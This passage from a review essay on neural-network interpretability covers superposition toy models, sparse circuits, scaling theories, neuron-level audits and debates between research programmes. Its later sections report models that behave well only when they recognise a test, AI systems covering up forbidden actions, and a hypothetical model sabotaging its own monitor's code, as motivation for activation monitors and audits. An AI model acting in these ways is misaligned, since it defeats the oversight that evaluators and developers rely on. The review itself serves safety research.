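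Ordinary training learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third lowest, and never the four in between. The researchers' diagnosis was that it had settled on a solution that ignores the distant digits it needs. They therefore added a second term to the loss,

λ × the average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²,

which required two heads in the second layer to make the running sum available. The same small network then reached 99%. Its attention was similar to that of the first successful network, except that one head looked at all the necessary digits at once.

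This explanation proved useful, though supplying the key intermediate value might also help if a different diagnosis were correct. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require distant information, and that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single row. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier diagnosis applies to transformers that read numbers as a sequence and not to multiplication itself.

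### Training models to have readable circuits

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models similar to GPT-2 in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary, dense model.

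In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this in one sparse model is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first MLP detect quotation marks and distinguish single from double. An attention head in layer 10 then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. These connections still do the task after the researchers remove the rest of the model, and deleting only these connections makes the model fail.

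*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, on a set of simple tasks, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones interpretable, far more than in dense models.

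For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger sparse models improve both, but they are inefficient to train, and dense models take less compute to run. OpenAI says that its sparse models are much smaller than leading models and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Even for a task such as tracking a variable's type, OpenAI gave only a partial explanation.

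A circuit in a sparse model also may not match the circuit a dense model uses for the same task. The researchers have begun to address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations at each layer.

### Representations more than algorithms

Periodic representations of numbers also appear in language models. Several language models share the periods 2, 5 and 10, whereas the frequencies in the small networks change with the random seed. The shared periods probably come from decimal notation, so they may reflect the models' training text more than any general law of learning.

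Parts of algorithms have carried over to language models, such as adding up many weak votes for an answer and rotating a curve to compare two quantities, but no study has shown a whole algorithm carrying over. The Clock remains a plausible description of how some models combine two numbers, but researchers have not isolated the step that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

These findings may also depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. The addition studies used models or sums in which each number is a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which reads each digit separately, must need further steps to assemble a number, and that models of other sizes may learn different methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. The models whose methods for multiplying or closing quotation marks can be read in full are small, and the researchers controlled their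 training.

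## General principles proposed from small networks, 2022 to 2026

Principles of learning found in small networks might carry over to language models, although whole algorithms have not. Researchers have used small networks to argue that models store features in overlapping directions, that they learn skills in discrete units, and that the shapes in their activations come from patterns in the training data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) cite settings simple enough to solve mathematically as part of the evidence that such a theory is emerging. But a solved setting only shows what follows from its assumptions, and the same ideas are much harder to test in a language model.

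### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how it could arise. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

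x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The network stores feature i in the direction W_i, which is column i of the matrix W. The entry of WᵀW for features i and j is W_i · W_j, which measures how much their directions overlap. Training minimises the squared error, with errors on more important features counting more.

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

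To see how the pentagon works, take five directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and all other pairs by cos 144° = −0.81. When one feature is active, its neighbours therefore receive small false signals. A bias of −0.31 cancels these, and ReLU removes everything negative:

| Active features | WᵀWx | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
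| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network returns 0.69 instead of 1, so the squared error is about 0.1. If all five features matter equally, a network that stores only two of them has an average error of 0.6, because the active feature is missing three times out of five. Without the bias and ReLU, the pentagon's false signals would produce an error of 1.5, so a purely linear network does better without overlap.

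The last row of the table shows an error caused by overlap. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the network returns only feature 2, which is not. Sparsity determines how often such errors can happen. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs and exactly one on 16%. If each is active 10% of the time, these figures are 8% and 33%, and at 1% they are 0.1% and 5%. When features are rare, the network therefore gains from storing all five and seldom makes these errors.

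With two features and one dimension, a network can either drop one feature or store both in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each arrangement and found that the best one switches abruptly as the sparsity or relative importance of the features changes. Trained networks behaved the same way.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of larger ones that have a neuron for every feature, but wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their results applied to real networks.

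Neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two neurons represent two perpendicular features at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although the features don't interfere with each other.

### Overlap and the benefits of size

As language models grow, their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to explain this. They gave the features different frequencies and used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped.

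When features overlap little, the network stores the most frequent ones almost perfectly and omits the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. When features overlap strongly, the network stores all of them, and the loss comes from interference between them.

The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, because the squares of a unit vector's m components add to 1 and each has the same average. Doubling the number of dimensions, called the model's width, should therefore halve the loss from interference. In the toy model, the loss fell as 1/m for many distributions of frequency, except when the frequencies dropped off very steeply.

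Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The squared overlaps between the models' output directions for different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04).

Some overlap is unavoidable in these models because more than 50,000 tokens share at most a few thousand dimensions. Random directions would also give overlaps of 1/m, so that measurement is weak evidence of what training has achieved. The loss exponent is better evidence, but wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They present this part of their argument as a conceptual discussion.

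### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is also what makes individual neurons hard to interpret, researchers have to undo the overlap before they can study a network. They usually do this by training a sparse autoencoder to turn a layer's activations h into a longer list of features f and back again. In a common version,

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d,

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j.

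The first term keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active for any one input. Each column of W_d is then a candidate for one of the overlapping directions.

Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 researchers were using it on models with billions of weights. They also list its failures, which include features that never become active, features that duplicate others, and features that split into several narrower ones. Different random seeds can also produce different features from the same model, which makes it hard to argue that any one set contains the features the model uses.

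Some results from sparse autoencoders nevertheless fit the theory. In InceptionV1, Gorton used them to separate some polysemantic neurons into features that each responded to a narrower range of things.

### The founding examples reconsidered

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had co-written "Zoom In" and now works at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and begins with two cases from InceptionV1.

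The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a news article in Chinese, reports that Cammarata re-examined this neuron and found that it responds to V shapes, including the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it. The older method generated an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, and such images tended to pick up whiskers and fur because animals are common in the training data. Cammarata constrained the generated images to activate the network more as real ones do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

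The other case is Olah and colleagues' example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread across a group of dog neurons. They supposed that the network stored the feature there for later neurons to read out, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, gradient tracing and ablations suggested that the neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has symmetrical sides. Both properties are useful for recognising cars and dogs, so the signal continues to the circuits for both. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind the superposition account requires.

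Cammarata also trained an improved version of InceptionV1, changing the architecture to help the deep layers learn but keeping the same size and data. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the new network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while large ones had neurons for particular kinds.

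高 describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata reduced one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable but covered broader categories. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run out of neurons.

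Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect new features related to those it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think these features were unrelated, but each was a reasonable extension of the one before.

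A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the new percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

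The re-examination seriously weakens the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. But "V shape" and "facing the camera" are broad descriptions, and a broad enough description can fit almost any collection of images. A better test would be to predict how strongly new images will activate a neuron, or what will happen when the neuron is removed.

### Testing the neurons of a language model

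Goodfire published tests of this kind in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only some groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced what activated each neuron and what its output affected. Most neurons had a single computational role or one far more important than the others.

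AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which is easy to distinguish from text about, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that the method could undo at best. Using the descriptions, the researchers also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

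These tests support the idea that neurons are useful units of study, at least when strongly active. But Tigges and colleagues describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic", meaning that they have more than one meaning.

The best-documented reply concerns the finding that few neurons matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

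| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The result for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts but about 18% of all active neurons, because they left the model's one always-active expert untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed selective largely because the model had already sent similar tokens to the same expert.

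Even so, a model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a token when each neuron has one clear function. The reply challenges the idea that a large model's computation is small enough to follow. It does not test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives evidence for using neurons to interpret models by looking at what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many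 neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two more general criticisms of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true because they measure different things. ARC's work on its 432-weight network had already shown that describing neurons is easier than explaining a whole network.

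### What the toy model establishes

The experiments with toy networks show that a network that must reproduce many rare, independent features will overlap them when it has fewer dimensions than features. This conclusion doesn't depend on the examples from InceptionV1, so the reinterpretation of those examples doesn't affect it.

The toy model also doesn't predict what Cammarata's ten-neuron layer should have learned. In the toy model, all features are equally related, and the network is trained only to reproduce each one separately. A network that classifies photographs can merge ten curve detectors into one and lose little, because the ten features are related and later layers may not need the distinction. The toy model leaves out this option, so the experiment is evidence against applying it to that layer but doesn't show that the model is wrong.

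In language models, Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied MLP neurons, whereas Liu and colleagues studied the directions a model uses to score tokens. A model could have mostly clear neurons and still represent its vocabulary in heavily overlapping directions. The case for superposition is now strongest in the residual stream and the output weights, where there are clearly more things to represent than dimensions. The claim that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons is much less secure than when researchers began building sparse autoencoders.

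### Learning in discrete units

Superposition offers one reason why loss falls smoothly as models get larger. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed another, which also explains why some abilities appear suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, called quanta, that the model either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

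Suppose each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that the k-th most common one is needed with probability

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let the loss on a prediction be b if the model lacks the quantum it needs and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

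L_n = a Σ_(k≤n) p_k + b Σ_(k>n) p_k = a + (b − a) Σ_(k>n) p_k.

The last sum is the probability of needing a quantum that the model hasn't learned. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation:

Σ_(k>n) k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α) / α,

with k running from n to infinity. The loss therefore approaches a, and the remaining gap shrinks as n^(−α). With α = 0.4, doubling the number of quanta reduces the gap by 24%.

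If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the number of weights N, and the gap shrinks as N^(−α). The gap shrinks more slowly with the number of training examples D. If learning a quantum takes τ examples that use it, a model trained on D examples can learn every quantum with D p_k ≥ τ. The number learned is then proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the gap shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)).

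Michaud and colleagues tested this on a task with 500 subtasks. Part of the input specifies the subtask, and the rest is a string of 100 bits. In each subtask, the network has to compute whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. The researchers set α to 0.4, so subtask i occurred with frequency proportional to i^(−1.4).

The networks had one hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted power laws. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

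The experiment confirms that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve. But the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task, so the result is not evidence that ordinary text has the same structure.

### Do language models learn this way?

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as their theory predicts when a token requires only one quantum. On most tokens the loss fell at several sizes. This is consistent with the theory if predicting those tokens requires several quanta, but a gradual process with no discrete units would look much the same. Even the sudden drops could be noise, because the researchers had only one training run for each size.

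They also tried to find the quanta. They computed the gradient of the loss on each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate the same mechanism. Many groups made sense. One contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed.

If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies. Across the first six Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, so the group sizes should fall as k^(−1.083). The measured exponent was about −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

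The agreement is weak because the theory depends on how far the exponent exceeds 1. The measured excess, α, is 0.24, almost three times the expected 0.083. With an uncertainty of 0.2, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so doubling the number of weights might remove anywhere from 3% to 26% of the remaining loss. That range also includes 0.35, the parameter exponent that Liu and colleagues use for another set of models, known as Chinchilla, so the measurement is too imprecise to support the theory over a rival.

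Later papers keep the idea of separate skills but describe differently how models acquire them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of more weights well but usually underestimates the effect of more training steps. In its alternative model, networks learn skills one after another. With some optimisers, the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n, so extra training helps as much as extra weights. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from a model of how data points cluster, giving a reason for a frequency distribution that Michaud and colleagues had assumed. But it suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, which makes sharp transitions less likely.

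Quantization and strong superposition also give different reasons why larger models do better. In the quantization model, a large model has skills that a small one lacks. Under strong superposition, the small model already represents all the features, and the large one represents them with less interference. Liu and colleagues point out that the quantization model behaves like theirs when features overlap little, and they argue that features in language models overlap a lot. Both effects could occur in one model, since representing a word is different from being able to use it, but scaling curves alone can't show how much each contributes.

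The principle is most convincing for the cases that suggested it. Induction heads form over a short period of training, and the two-layer networks that Kunin and colleagues studied learn one frequency after another. Michaud and colleagues write that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete in this way.

### Geometry inherited from data

Other researchers have tried to predict the shapes in a network's activations from the data alone. Shai and colleagues (2024) started from the fact that an ideal predictor has to keep track of the probability of each state that the process producing its input could be in.

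Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it prints the letter of its current state with probability 80% and each of the other letters with probability 10%. It then stays in the same state with probability 90% and moves to each of the others with probability 5%. Someone who sees only the letters starts by considering all three states equally likely.

After the letter "a", the observer's beliefs about the machine's three states are 80%, 10% and 10%. The machine may then change state, so the beliefs for the next step are 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%. If the next letter is "b", the observer multiplies each belief by the probability of "b" in that state and rescales the results to total 100%, which gives 37.5%, 55.5% and 7%.

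Each set of beliefs corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B or C. The possible sequences of letters produce a pattern of points that can be very intricate. Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol from processes of this kind, and found the predicted pattern in the activations using only a linear map.

The theory predicts the shape before anyone looks inside the network. The test is more demanding for some processes than for others. In the example above, the beliefs can be calculated from the probabilities of the next letter, so any accurate network must contain the same information near its output. In other processes, different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next letter but different probabilities for later ones. A network that represents those beliefs differently must be representing more than the probabilities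 of the next letter.

The calculation requires a known process with hidden states, which nobody has for ordinary text. Karkada and colleagues (2026) instead derive shapes from measurable correlations in the data. As an example of such a derivation, suppose the association between two months of the year in a text depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, with a strength of 4 for a month and itself, 2 for neighbours, 1 for months two apart and 0 otherwise. These strengths form a 12 × 12 circulant table, like those in Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machines.

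Multiplying a wave by this table changes only its size. The table multiplies a constant list by 10, waves with one cycle per year by about 8.5, waves with two cycles by 5, and all faster waves by 2 or less. A model with limited room would do best to keep the patterns with the largest multipliers. After the constant, the patterns with the largest multipliers are cos(2πn/12) and sin(2πn/12), which together place month n on a circle.

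These are the same Fourier features that small networks learn for modular addition, but here they arise without any arithmetic. This may explain why circles and helices appear in language models. It also means a circle in the activations is weak evidence for an algorithm such as the Clock, because correlations in the text could produce the circle even if the model never rotates anything.

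## Rival research programmes, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025, researchers could explain a few tiny networks almost completely, but they understood only fragments of large language models. They disagreed about what to work on next. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field, including one that studies how models develop during training and another that asks models to interpret themselves. The main dispute is whether researchers should still try to explain a large network completely.

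### DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who led the decoding of the modular addition network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue for working directly on problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence turns out well, and for measuring progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test that stands in for the real goal. It is a good one if success would persuade the researchers that they were closer to that goal.

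Their main example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction v in the activations that was associated with being evaluated, and subtracted some multiple c of it:

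h → h − cv.

Subtracting the direction raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, and nobody had to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda stressed in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods. Subtracting a direction can have other effects, so the 8% is not a clean measurement of how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it did show that the original 0% was misleading.

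The team was also influenced by its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, hoping for a way to turn any activation into readable features. It found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but could not say what a lower reconstruction error meant or how low it had to be. After six months of this work, the team had learned little about whether its original hope was realistic.

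The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also gave poor results for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. These failures are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against reverse engineering in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that more ambitious goals might succeed with time and investment, and does not ask others to stop pursuing them. Nanda himself is more pessimistic than the paper, and Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with him, reported his view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

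The case for the pragmatic programme is that researchers easily fool themselves, that incomplete understanding has already helped with real problems, and that powerful AI may arrive before anyone has a complete understanding. The team allows for curiosity-driven research, as long as researchers eventually test it.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Others defended it in replies to the DeepMind team. One commenter argued that major discoveries seldom come from planning for impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Newton and Darwin are examples drawn only from successes, so they are better evidence for letting some researchers follow their curiosity than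 for any particular agenda.

A stronger argument is that measuring performance selects for work that scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability methods require more resources than black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, yet have to beat them on the same metric. By that standard, nobody would have worked out how the modular addition network operates, because computers could already add.

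Full understanding would also let investigators show that a mechanism is absent, which partial understanding cannot do. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it. An investigator might find confused reasoning inside the model that explains the choice innocently, but another mechanism elsewhere in the model could have made the same choice deliberately. Ruling this out requires accounting for everything that could have affected the output.

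Some researchers at Anthropic are still working on what stands in the way. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the hope of reading a network as one reads a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Suppose feature i adds its value times a direction w_i to the residual stream, and a later feature j reads the stream along a direction r_j. The strength of the connection between them is then

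r_j · w_i.

If features outnumber dimensions, many of these products cannot be zero. In the pentagon from the toy model of superposition, for example, neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 although nothing in the task relates them. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear to have a strong connection. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

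They trained a one-layer transformer, broke it down into connections of this kind, and scored each connection by how much it changed the model's outputs and whether the change helped. If researchers could reliably identify the interference, they could delete it and interpret the connections that remained. OpenAI instead addresses the same difficulty during training, by preventing most connections from forming in its weight-sparse models.

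### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues proposed instead to study how training shapes networks in general, using mathematics modelled on mechanics, the branch of physics that explains motion by forces. In their analogy, a network moves through the space of possible weights, and the gradient of the loss is the force that moves it. Researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. On this view, networks are hard to understand because so many parts interact, not because anything is hidden.

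Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise predict aggregate quantities, such as test performance. Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from first principles, makes numerical predictions and has stated limits. They expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular addition fits awkwardly with that expectation, because it is such a case and theorists have derived the features a network learns on it in unusual detail. Simon and colleagues do, however, count solvable cases of this sort as a source of intuition about larger systems.

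The theory has had some practical success with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Suppose a neuron adds up m inputs of size about 1, and a training step moves each weight by a small amount η in the direction that raises the sum. The sum rises by ηm, so doubling the number of inputs doubles the effect of each step unless engineers also halve η. Such scaling rules let engineers tune a small model, with less compute, and carry the settings over to a large one.

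Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and interpretability to be its biology. The physics would explain how mechanisms arise in training and put the working assumptions of interpretability on a firm footing. There are four of these in most circuit research:

- Linearity: features are directions, so their contributions add up.
- Sparsity: only a few features or connections matter for any one input.
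- Locality: a computation occupies a small part of the network, which one can study separately.
- Composition: simple parts combine into larger ones without changing what they do.

Researchers mostly adopt these assumptions because they are convenient and often seem to work. A theory could predict which data and architectures they should hold for, and how large the errors are when they hold only approximately. It might also provide a formal definition of a feature, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

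Interpretability would in turn supply phenomena to explain. This has already happened with modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier features by reverse-engineering a network, and others later derived them from the training process. Induction heads have a similar history.

Reviewers of the paper were divided. One, whose own research fits the programme, welcomed the comparison with mechanics. Another praised the paper as a survey but was not convinced by its title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and objected that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known. Engineers use the scaling rules, but could have found them by experiment or with a toy model. The sceptical reviewer also noted that learning mechanics cannot identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it cannot be used to audit that network. This is true, but Simon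 and colleagues never intended the theory to describe everything. The more serious complaint is that it has made few new predictions that matter to people who build large models.

A reader of this review suspected that theorists are studying the wrong thing and that they lack a theory of data. The reviewer replied that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

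### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had been the best-known advocate of decomposing networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, and several developments had made near-term results more urgent.

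Written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect activations directly. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led the models to act as they did.

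The team is continuing some basic science on how models think and how their training generalises to new situations, but much of this work describes models at a higher level than circuits. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) separate a small set of representations that a model can report and reason with from a much larger amount of automatic processing. They find these representations with a method that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

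Other tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

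The training rewards the descriptions only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true or readable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but says that they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Even a perfectly accurate description would not be a recovered algorithm, because it gives the information a model holds at one moment and omits the steps that produced it.

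### Is a complete account possible, and does anyone need it?

The evidence so far favours the pessimists about large models. ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights, and attribution graphs leave out much of what happens in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, ARC's standard is unusually strict, and ordinary training does nothing to make networks readable. A pessimist should reconsider if researchers explained a series of trained networks, each ten times larger than the last, with effort that grew no faster than the networks. The evidence would be stronger if they could then use the explanation to estimate how often some rare failure occurs, and confirm the estimate. An optimist should lose confidence if the unexplained part stayed about the same size through several more years of work, even in models trained to be sparse.

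People who agree about this can still disagree about whether a complete account is necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report results that each side can cite. They used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so someone who only wanted a detector would choose the classifier. But the neurons also helped show that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. A test of the model's answers could easily miss this, so the investigation needed evidence from inside the model, though not a complete account of it.

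Blind audits could do more than further argument to settle this question. One group would plant hidden behaviours in models, and another would search for them without knowing what kinds to expect. If partial methods found nearly all of them, including kinds the methods' inventors had not anticipated, the demand for completeness would look excessive. It would count strongly against the pragmatists if a model passed such checks and then did something they were meant to catch, because of a mechanism in a part of the model nobody had examined.

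### Dissection or the mathematics of training

Principles have come from both dissecting trained networks and developing theory. Dissection came before theory for Fourier features and induction heads, but Varma and colleagues used theory to predict ungrokking before they observed it. Theory also came first for the patterns of belief that Shai and colleagues found in transformers. A description of one trained network may depend on its random seed, and a theorem may depend on assumptions that no real model meets.

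Researchers who trust dissection should be impressed by a theory that predicted, before training, which circuit a network would learn from ordinary text, and when. So far, theorists have done this only for tasks with a simple mathematical structure. Theorists would be most unsettled by the discovery of a mechanism that mattered to the behaviour of many large models with different designs but did not show up in the aggregate quantities that learning mechanics describes. The theory could then be correct and still fail to explain what people most want to know.

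### What automation changes

Part of the pessimism about complete accounts comes from the labour they require, and AI agents now do much of that labour. Cammarata proposes studying networks through experiments "at agentic scale", and agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents were better at discovering what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had access to the team's translated activations.

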